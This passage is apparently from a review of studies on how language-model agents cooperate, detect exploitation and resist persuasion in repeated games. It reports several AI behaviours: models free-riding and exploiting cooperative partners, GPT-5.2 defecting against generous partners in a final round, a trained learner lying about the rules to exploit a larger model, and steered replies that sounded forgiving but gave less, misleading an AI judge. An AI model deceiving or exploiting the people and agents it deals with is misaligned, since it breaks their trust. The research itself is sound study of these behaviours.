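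Switching permanently to hares is the wrong response to a partner that breaks only some of its promises. In another version, the program broke its promise in a random half of rounds. The other three players would have averaged 5 points a round if they had kept hunting the stag, and 3 if they had always hunted hares. Instead, their cooperation fell from 97% to 48% over five rounds and they averaged 2.37. But five rounds are too few to tell reliably whether a partner breaks half its promises or nearly all of them.

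Doubt about messages can also undermine cooperation when everyone is honest. El Mir and colleagues arranged four players in a ring, so that each saw only its two neighbours' messages. When the prompt disclosed this restriction, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When it didn't, they did so in every round. The researchers attribute the difference to agents worrying about players they can't hear. However, the prompt that disclosed the restriction also asked whether it was "safe to cooperate", and the other left out the number of players. Even when everyone could see every message, cooperation was 70% with the first style of prompt and 100% with the second, so the wording could account for some of the effect.

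An agent can't verify in advance that a partner will keep a promise, but it can limit the damage from a broken one by starting with small stakes. It can also hand its move to a mediator, or it can ask for a contract and check whether the partner has signed before choosing its move.

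## Longer reasoning before acting

An agent can think for longer without a record of its partners, a trusted third party or proof attached to messages. Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have trained some, called reasoning models, to do this at length. An agent that thinks longer might notice that a partner is exploiting it, or it might become less willing to cooperate with anyone. Either change would reduce its losses to bad partners, so only a test that includes good partners can distinguish the two changes.

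### Free-riding in groups of copies

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds of a public goods game in which agents could pay to enforce cooperation. Each round had three steps:

1. Each agent joined one of two groups. Only one of them allowed its members to reward and punish each other.
2. Each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's pool. The pool grew by 60% and paid out equally to all members.
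3. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens. For one token, a member could give another member one token or take three away from it.

If all seven agents joined the group with sanctions and left them unused, each would earn 52 tokens when all contributed everything and 40 when all contributed nothing. But a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so each agent does better by letting the others contribute. Punishing free riders also costs tokens, so each agent would rather leave that to the others.

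| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | – | 93% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
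| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less than the ordinary ones. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with effort across its three rows, which suggests that the amount of thinking is not the whole cause. The high-effort setting also produced more free riders, although it had only one run, as did o1-preview.

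As in the long-history games, every player was a copy of the same model, so the study can't show whether reasoning models resist exploitation better. The ordinary models almost never met a free rider, and they preferred rewards to punishments. They gave at most one punishment for every two rewards, while people gave five punishments for every three rewards.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in one-shot games. In a four-player public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it first worked through fifteen reasoning steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one five-step version ended with an instruction to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Some of the drop may therefore come from the steps' content rather than their number.

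They also compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per model in each game. Each arrow runs from the cooperation rate without reasoning to the rate with reasoning.

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → its Thinking version | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

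Only the Claude pair compares one model with thinking on and off, and its behavior changed the least. In the other pairs, the two models also differ in training. A single round with a stranger gives an agent no basis for judging whether to trust its partner.

Li and Shirado then varied the mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four that played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed somewhat more. Longer reasoning thus made the agent harder to exploit but also led it to exploit others.

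The gap in one-round games has since closed, because newer models defect whether or not they reason, as Tewolde and colleagues found.

### Partners that demand the larger share

An experiment that tests for discernment needs partners that behave differently from one another. A constant defector is easy to spot, but an extorter is harder to deal with because it cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner while keeping most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 2012.

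A player's surplus is the points it earns above the 1 point for mutual defection. An extorter with a factor of 3 makes its own average surplus three times its partner's, whatever the partner does, by choosing the right probability of cooperating after each possible outcome.

Over a long game, the extorter has to start cooperating about as often as it stops, so its changes average out to zero. Let *D* be its own surplus in a round minus three times its partner's. If the expected change in its cooperation after each outcome is always *D*/13, then *D* must also average zero, which is exactly the three-to-one split. (Dividing by 13 keeps every probability between 0 and 1.)

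| Previous round | Extorter's surplus | Partner's surplus | *D* | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/13 = 69% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/13 = 0% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/13 = 54% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Against a partner that always cooperates, this extorter cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. The partner averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 points a round and the extorter 3.73, so their surpluses are 0.91 and 2.73. If the partner always defects, both players end up averaging 1 point a round.

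A victim that refuses to be extorted therefore earns 0.91 fewer points a round. Over 30 rounds, an agent that always cooperated with this extorter would expect about 55 points, and one that always defected would get 30. Tit-for-tat doesn't solve the problem either, because sooner or later both players defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again.

Refusal makes sense if the extorter can learn from it, since the extorter loses three times as much as the agent. Suppose the agent refuses for six rounds and the extorter then begins to cooperate every time. The agent loses about 5.5 points by refusing, then recovers them in five rounds by earning 3 points per round instead of 1.91. If refusal works only half the time, the agent needs ten rounds instead of five to break even on average. The agent does not recover the loss if the extorter never changes.

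### Telling generous partners from extortionate ones

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open models against scripted partners. One partner was the extorter in the table above, and another was a milder version of it. Two generous partners cooperated in the first round, always after the agent cooperated, and sometimes after it defected. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds with each partner.

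The researchers measured how much more often a model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones. They also measured how much less often it cooperated after a partner exploited it than after a round in which both cooperated. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Fall after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +53 | +93 |
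| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +33 | +47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +2 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | +7 | +14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 | −28 |

The reasoning models averaged +29 on the first measure and the instruction-tuned models −3. The reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection with extorters and came close to mutual cooperation with generous partners. Llama cooperated more after a partner had exploited it, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance. But individual models varied a lot around these averages, and Olmo, a reasoning model, told the partners apart less well than Gemma did.

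An agent can score well on these measures without getting a good result. Cooperating in every round earns more in the long run than any other policy against each of the four partners: 3 points a round with the generous ones, 2.54 with the mild extorter and 1.91 with the strong one. But an agent that always cooperated would score zero for discernment. The scripted extorters couldn't learn from a refusal, so models that refused them gave up points and gained nothing. The experiment is good evidence that some reasoning models detect how their partner behaves, but it can't show that this protected them.

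Jung and colleagues also ran one-round games in which the agent saw a stranger's public score. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, compared with 37 points for instruction-tuned models. But when told their choice would stay private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score than against those with a score just below perfect.

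### Calculating for one round

Qwen3-8B's written reasoning helps explain how a model can pay more attention to its partner and still cooperate less. In round 14 of one game, it estimated from the history that its partner cooperated about half the time. It calculated that defecting would earn 3 points on average and cooperating 1.5, so it defected.

The calculation is correct for a single round, but it assumes that the partner's chance of cooperating stays the same whatever the agent does. An agent that repeats the calculation every round will defect against everybody, no matter how well it predicts what they will do.

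Jung and colleagues tried to correct this by adding one sentence reminding the model that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total over the game. The difference in Qwen's cooperation between generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points. Qwen kept cooperating with generous partners, while its cooperation with extorters fell sharply with or without the reminder. Llama's difference changed little, from −12 to −10. The reminder therefore helped one model that could already tell the partners apart. Jung and colleagues tested a single wording on two models, so a paraphrase might work less well.

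Other experiments also suggest that models respond to how long they are told the game will last. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave small open models identical records of past play and found that their choices depended on whether the instructions described a final round or possible further ones. Removing the reasoning altogether doesn't make models discerning. In the long-history experiments of Liu and colleagues, three models that answered directly cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma, even when they could see no history.

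Longer reasoning can even increase cooperation when the prompt gives a reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models playing a one-round prisoner's dilemma how similar their decisions were to their partner's. Six of nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Higher reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to those given by a formula that treats the similarity score as the chance that the partner will change its move in the same way. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise, so a partner able to supply its own score could exploit them.

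What the model reasons about also matters. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube measured this in the 14-billion-parameter model described earlier. Against constant cooperators and constant defectors, about 31% of its sentences went to identifying the partner's strategy. Against partners whose strategies were harder to identify, that share halved, and by the middle of the game nearly half of the reasoning went to reciting past rounds and backtracking. The model's belief about its partner typically settled 29% of the way through its reasoning against a constant defector and 88% of the way through against a tit-for-tat player. When it remained unsure, it leaned towards defection, which helps explain its poor results against tit-for-tat.

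### Tests on newer models

The two studies from 2025 used models that their developers have since replaced, and SODE used only small models. Newer tests show a smaller difference between models that reason and models that don't.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended thinking and 39.8% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking and 28.5% without it. The company that built a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's reasoning capability, size or generation.

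An overall rate can hide discernment, because cooperating more with good partners and less with bad ones would cancel out. Affonso therefore also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round:

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
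| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, responded strongly to its partner. GPT-5 Nano is newer but hardly cooperated with anyone. Llama cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, so a partner could do well by defecting.

The most direct test on newer models is *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted generous or extortionate partners, whose reputations and virtual facial expressions of emotion also varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all with reasoning switched on, cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones.

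For comparison, de Melo and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o without extended reasoning. Together, these models and the people from an earlier experiment cooperated in 74.4% of rounds with generous partners. The paper reports 33.4% for extortionate partners, but it gives the same figure for partners with a bad reputation, so one of the two is probably an error. Its other averages imply a rate of roughly 20% to 26% with extortionate partners.

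The newer models therefore discriminated more on average, mainly by cooperating more with generous partners, but this wasn't true of every model family. Once the researchers set aside other factors, the partner's strategy accounted for almost all of the variation in Claude's cooperation in both generations (0.957 in the older model, 0.954 in the newer). GPT's figure fell slightly, from 0.717 to 0.685. Only Gemini's rose a lot, from 0.318 to 0.863. The two generations also differ in training and scale, and the researchers asked only the newer models to explain every move in the main runs.

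A second game suggests that training explains much of the improvement. De Melo and colleagues changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best whatever the partner did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were matching their partner's defections, while the newer ones cooperated in every round. When the researchers set the newer models' thinking effort to the minimum, the only defection was one by Claude. The researchers conclude that a clean test would have to switch thinking on and off in one fixed model. Calculating a break-even share from that test would also require the points earned with each kind of partner.

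The newer models behaved very differently in the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in that round, while Gemini 3 Flash's choice depended on the partner's reputation and expression. GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners, even though it had distinguished good partners from bad ones for most of the game. Defecting against a cooperator earned it 7 points instead of 5 and left the partner with 2.

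## Training agents to reciprocate

Prompts, partner models, records and checks leave the language model's weights unchanged. A developer can also train the model to reciprocate without special instructions. The usual method is reinforcement learning, but when two agents use it to learn against each other, both tend to become greedy.

### Why ordinary training makes agents greedy

Piche and colleagues studied this with a game they call Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds:

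1. Each player gets a private hand (rock, paper or scissors), and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1.
2. The players take turns to send one message each.
3. Both propose at the same moment how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, each player gets coins in proportion to its proposal.
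4. Both see the hands and proposals before the next round, so a lie comes to light.

Two honest players that always give the coins to the winning hand together earn 100 points a round, or 50 each on average. Two greedy players that always ask for all ten coins get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

The researchers trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves in Trust-and-Split, the prisoner's dilemma and Split No-Comm. In Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls without sending messages, and each can see how much the other values the items. Each model learned only from its own points, and all of them ended up at the greedy payoff in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to report their hands honestly but still ask for all the coins.

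In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent plays many games, and the moves that turned out better than average become more likely. This method treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Consider a prisoner's dilemma partner that responds only to the agent's last move, and let *r* be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 to 2 points now and gains 3*r* or 4*r* points in the next round. Cooperating therefore always loses points if *r* is below a quarter and always gains them if *r* is above two thirds. A model that cooperates out of habit, without firmly reciprocating, probably has a low *r*, so its partner learns to defect. Both models learn to defect at the same time, and the update ignores the fact that each agent's defections are teaching the other to defect.

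Piche and colleagues tried rewarding each agent for the two players' total score. The resulting agents earned 49.9 points a round with each other, almost the maximum. But punishing a greedy partner lowers the total, so these agents had no reason to learn to do so. Against greedy agents they earned 17.5 points while the greedy agents earned 50.6. They would have earned 25 by asking for all ten coins whenever they held the winning hand, so they seem to have conceded coins even then.

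### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that reciprocate, the researchers adapted a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small neural networks. It changes the credit that training gives to each move. Let *A*(*t*) be the agent's advantage in round *t*, meaning how much better the rest of the game went for it than expected, and let *B*(*t*) be the partner's advantage. Ordinary training makes the agent's move in round *t* more or less likely in proportion to *A*(*t*). Advantage Alignment uses

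*A*(*t*) + *βγB*(*t*)*S*(*t*), where *S*(*t*) = *γA*(*t* − 1) + *γ*²*A*(*t* − 2) + …

*S*(*t*) sums up how well the game has gone for the agent so far. The discount *γ* makes recent rounds count more, and *β* sets the strength of the added term. The term favours moves that help the partner if the game has gone well, and moves that hurt the partner if it has gone badly.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the partner, with *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9, the settings Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent's advantage in the only previous round was +2, *S* is 1.8 and the credit for cooperating is −1 + 2.43 = 1.43. If it was −2, the credit is −1 − 2.43 = −3.43. Ordinary training would give −1 in both cases and discourage cooperation regardless of the previous round.

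Duque and colleagues derive the added term by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own return and is more likely to choose actions that bring it a higher return. The agent can then influence the partner by changing the returns on the partner's actions. If the partner did something good for the agent in an earlier round, the agent should encourage more of it by raising the partner's return in later rounds. The agent does this through its own later moves, which is why the formula multiplies the agent's past advantages by the partner's present one. In their experiments with small networks, the method produced a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

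They also proved that the added term vanishes when neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Permanent mutual defection is one such case, so the method can't move two agents out of it once they have settled there. Language models have an advantage here because they usually begin with some willingness to cooperate.

Piche and colleagues made two main changes for language models. The first was to how they estimated advantages. A common method samples several answers to one prompt and compares each with their average, but in a long game every conversation soon becomes unique. The researchers instead ran groups of games with the same random seed, so that the players got the same hands. They then compared the points each game earned from a given round onward with the average of the other games in its group. This cancels out the luck of the hands, leaving the effect of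 what the agents did.

The second change was a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. The agent played against one of them in half of its games, which kept it from adapting only to its latest behavior.

The researchers removed each component in turn and trained each version three times. The table shows average points per round when the agents played each other. Purely greedy play earns 1, 82.5 and 27.5 points in the three games.

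| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents turned greedy in every game. Of the other two components, the buffer mattered only in Split No-Comm and the group baseline only in Trust-and-Split, where the hands and messages make the results noisier.

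Calculating the term requires the partner's advantages, so training needs access to both players' rewards. A developer can easily get these when running both sides of a simulated game, but not when dealing with other people's agents, so the agent cannot learn directly from those dealings. Once trained, the agent needs only the messages and results that any player would see.

### Results against different partners

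The main experiments trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, eight times from different random seeds. The table shows what each kind of agent earned per round in Trust-and-Split with each kind of partner.

| Agent | Greedy partner | Unconditional cooperator | Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

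Compared with a greedy agent, the reciprocating agent earned 1.3 points a round less with greedy partners and 11.6 more with reciprocating ones. If all partners were either greedy or reciprocating, reciprocity would therefore earn more on average when more than about 10% of them reciprocated. But greed earns more with partners who always cooperate, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

Compared with unconditional cooperation, Advantage Alignment scored 8.7 points higher with greedy partners and 5.0 points lower with unconditional cooperators. If all partners are one of these two types, it scores higher on average when more than about 36% of them are greedy.

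In Trust-and-Split, the agents earned 44.9 with unconditional cooperators while their partners earned 37.1, and Piche and colleagues describe the agents as partly exploitative. Much of this gap may come from failed training runs, since two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two runs earned what the ordinary greedy agents did with cooperators (50.6 against 17.5), the other six would have averaged about 43 points and their partners about 44. By the same calculation, the six successful runs would have earned about 46 with copies of themselves. In Split No-Comm, however, setting aside two greedy runs only narrows the gap, from the published 134.0 for the agents and 102.7 for the cooperators to about 131 and 114.

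Piche and colleagues also prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. The Trust-and-Split prompt defined cooperation as reporting one's hand honestly and asking for all ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one. It told the model to retaliate for one round after a lie or a greedy proposal. The prompts worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat only requires copying the letter of the partner's last move. In Trust-and-Split, the model also has to work out who has the winning hand, compare the partner's message with the hand revealed later, and recognise a greedy proposal. The experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model could follow the same instructions.

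### A learner trained to exploit

A partner that learns can search for an agent's weak points, which fixed greedy partners don't do. Piche and colleagues therefore froze an agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a fresh Qwen-2.5-7B against it, rewarding the learner only for its own points.

They first tried this with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight OpenAI model, at low reasoning effort. The learner did badly at first, then began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the example the researchers examined, GPT-OSS-120B spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying. A learner trained against GPT-5 nano found the same trick after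 about 150 steps, but the researchers ran that test only once.

Researchers then trained learners against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. The learners found no profitable exploit and converged on cooperation, the best response to an agent that returns both cooperation and greed. This is stronger evidence of protection than a good score against scripted defectors, because the learners could have discovered attacks that the researchers had not thought of. The test also measures usefulness, since the resulting cooperation benefited both sides.

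The Advantage Alignment agents had practised this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not, so the comparison does not show that those agents would resist unfamiliar tricks. The researchers didn't test GPT-OSS-120B at higher reasoning effort or with a warning that its partner might lie. A learner with a different algorithm or more training might also find an exploit that this one missed. But each run against GPT-OSS-120B took only about 56 hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

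In the runs that turned greedy, the probabilities of the generated outputs stopped matching those used in training, and the agents' language drifted until they often broke the required format. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split without adjusting the settings, all three runs failed and the model's outputs became malformed. Agents also turn greedy if the strength setting *β* is too low, but if it is too high, an agent can get credit for doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

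### Other partners, other rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed the need for an agent to see its partner's rewards. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its own moves. It then estimates what the outcome is worth to the partner by swapping the two players' roles in its own value estimates. Adding this estimate to its own value gives it a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives an adversarial one. The agent chooses between the two policies based on a running measure of the partner's cooperation.

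A frozen agent of this kind taught ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The method worked in four two-player games with small networks. Swapping roles makes sense only if both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order, so the method would misjudge a malicious adviser who wants the agent to fail.

A varied set of training partners may be enough to produce reciprocity without any special update. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. The agents had to work out from their partner's moves which kind it was, and they learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies,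 or told the agents who their partners were, they learned to defect.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner within a game is easy to extort, and in their experiments a new agent learned to extort a frozen, adaptable one. But when two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that know their partner's identity don't have to learn to adapt within a game, so this pressure to cooperate never develops. The finding complicates the case for partner models, because the ability to infer a partner's strategy and respond in the best way made these agents exploitable until their partners could be extorted too.

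None of these experiments had more than two learners in a game. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) contains a version of the Advantage Alignment formula for larger groups, which multiplies each of the other players' advantages by the same *S*(*t*) and adds up the results. *S*(*t*) measures how well the game has gone for the agent but not who was responsible, so after one player cheats, the added term favours moves that hurt all the other players, not just the cheater. Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players partly because, with two players, only the opponent could be responsible for a defection against the agent.

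### Training to resist and accept persuasion

Reciprocity protects an agent from a partner's conduct, but it doesn't help with a false argument in a conversation that ends before the truth comes out. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, addressed this with persuasion-balanced training. They produced their training data as follows:

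1. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each answered a trivia question and then discussed it for up to four turns.
2. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. As persuader it appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, and as listener it was either receptive or resistant. The alternatives formed a tree of possible conversations.
3. Each reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it.
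4. Where two alternative replies gave different answers, the one with the higher score became the preferred example.

The researchers balanced the examples of justified resistance and justified acceptance, then trained models to favour the preferred replies. For comparison, they trained other models on only one of the two types. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. Higher is better in the first two columns. The last column shows how often an adversary talked the model into a false belief on a separate set of questions.

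| Training | Correct after a false argument | Correct after a true argument | Adopted misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

The resistance-only model almost never accepted a correction, yet it would have ranked first if only resistance to misinformation had been measured. In some training runs, it had simply learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training improved both kinds of accuracy for the two Llama models, so its break-even share is zero for them. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 27.7 points on false arguments and lowered it by 6.4 points on true ones, so its break-even share for that model is about 19%.

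The balanced model also worked better in a team. When an untrained 70B model discussed trivia questions with an 8B one, the team's accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model went first. Balanced training of the larger model removed most of that difference and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made a balanced 8B model change its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision 96% of the time, while how confidently the other speaker worded things had no significant effect. The training seems to have taught the model to use knowledge it already had, which the models in Robinson and colleagues' adviser experiments often failed to do. The training would offer little protection on questions where the model's own probabilities are wrong.

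*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with training, testing five models on multiple-choice questions with simulated peers. Fine-tuning on correct answers made the models keep their own correct answers about 16 points less often and correct their mistakes 6.6 points more often. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers restored nearly all the lost resistance and kept some of the gain in corrections. Even the best version scored lower with peers (60.7%) than alone (65.6%). The models also saw each peer's past answers, but a peer counted as trustworthy if it had agreed with the model, whether or not it had been right. The test therefore can't show whether training taught the models to recognise reliable peers, which was Zhou and colleagues' aim in training on peers' records.

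This balance is harder to achieve with prompts. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone and then again after seeing four peers agree on a different answer. Unanimous wrong peers overturned 22.8% of the models' correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. They tried five prompts for quick answers, and any significant gain in resisting wrong peers came with a significant loss in accepting right ones. On MMLU, a prompt to reflect raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered acceptance by 15.3 points. The trade-off also appeared with a prompt they wrote specifically to avoid it.

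Working through the question before answering improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics where a model can derive the answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) likewise found that reasoning prompts did not reliably reduce harmful changes of mind while preserving helpful ones.

Hussain and Nielbo conclude that improving both requires information from outside the exchange. Balanced training seems to be a partial exception, since it improved both on trivia questions, which a model can't work out by reasoning. The extra information came from the model's own probabilities, which it had been underusing. But the trivia tests used conversations made the same way as the training data, and Hussain and Nielbo didn't test any trained models. Running a model with balanced training through their tests would show whether the gain extends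 to obscure facts.

### Steering internal features

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training it or altering its prompt. The developer finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait and adds some amount of it while the model runs. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, found such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, some with a recognisable meaning. He tested thousands of them on the fourth move of a prisoner's dilemma, after each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds.

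Adding a feature linked to "sacrifice" to Gemma-2B, a small Google model, produced an average defection probability of 22%, and subtracting it produced 69%. A "good-faith negotiation" feature lowered defection by 28 percentage points. These averages weight all 64 histories equally, and the partner had defected at least once in 56 of them. Most of the extra cooperation could therefore have gone to partners that had already defected, so the averages don't show whether the agent became more forgiving or more exploitable.

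*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) computed its steering directions by averaging the difference between a model's activations in contrasting replies, such as altruistic and selfish ones. Steering with the altruism direction raised the amount Qwen 2.5-7B gave a passive recipient from $15 to $55 out of $100. When the model had to decide how much to send a partner that had betrayed it, steering toward forgiveness made it talk about rebuilding confidence but send less, around $30. Another language model, acting as judge, rated these replies as highly forgiving, so a developer who tuned the steering by such ratings would have misjudged its effect.

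Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate direction for how altruistic the model expects others to be. Steering this direction changed the model's predictions about its partner more than steering the model's own altruism did, so a developer might be able to make an agent more wary of others without making it less generous. But all the games were one-shot, so the results don't show whether a steered agent would change its expectations after seeing what its partner did.
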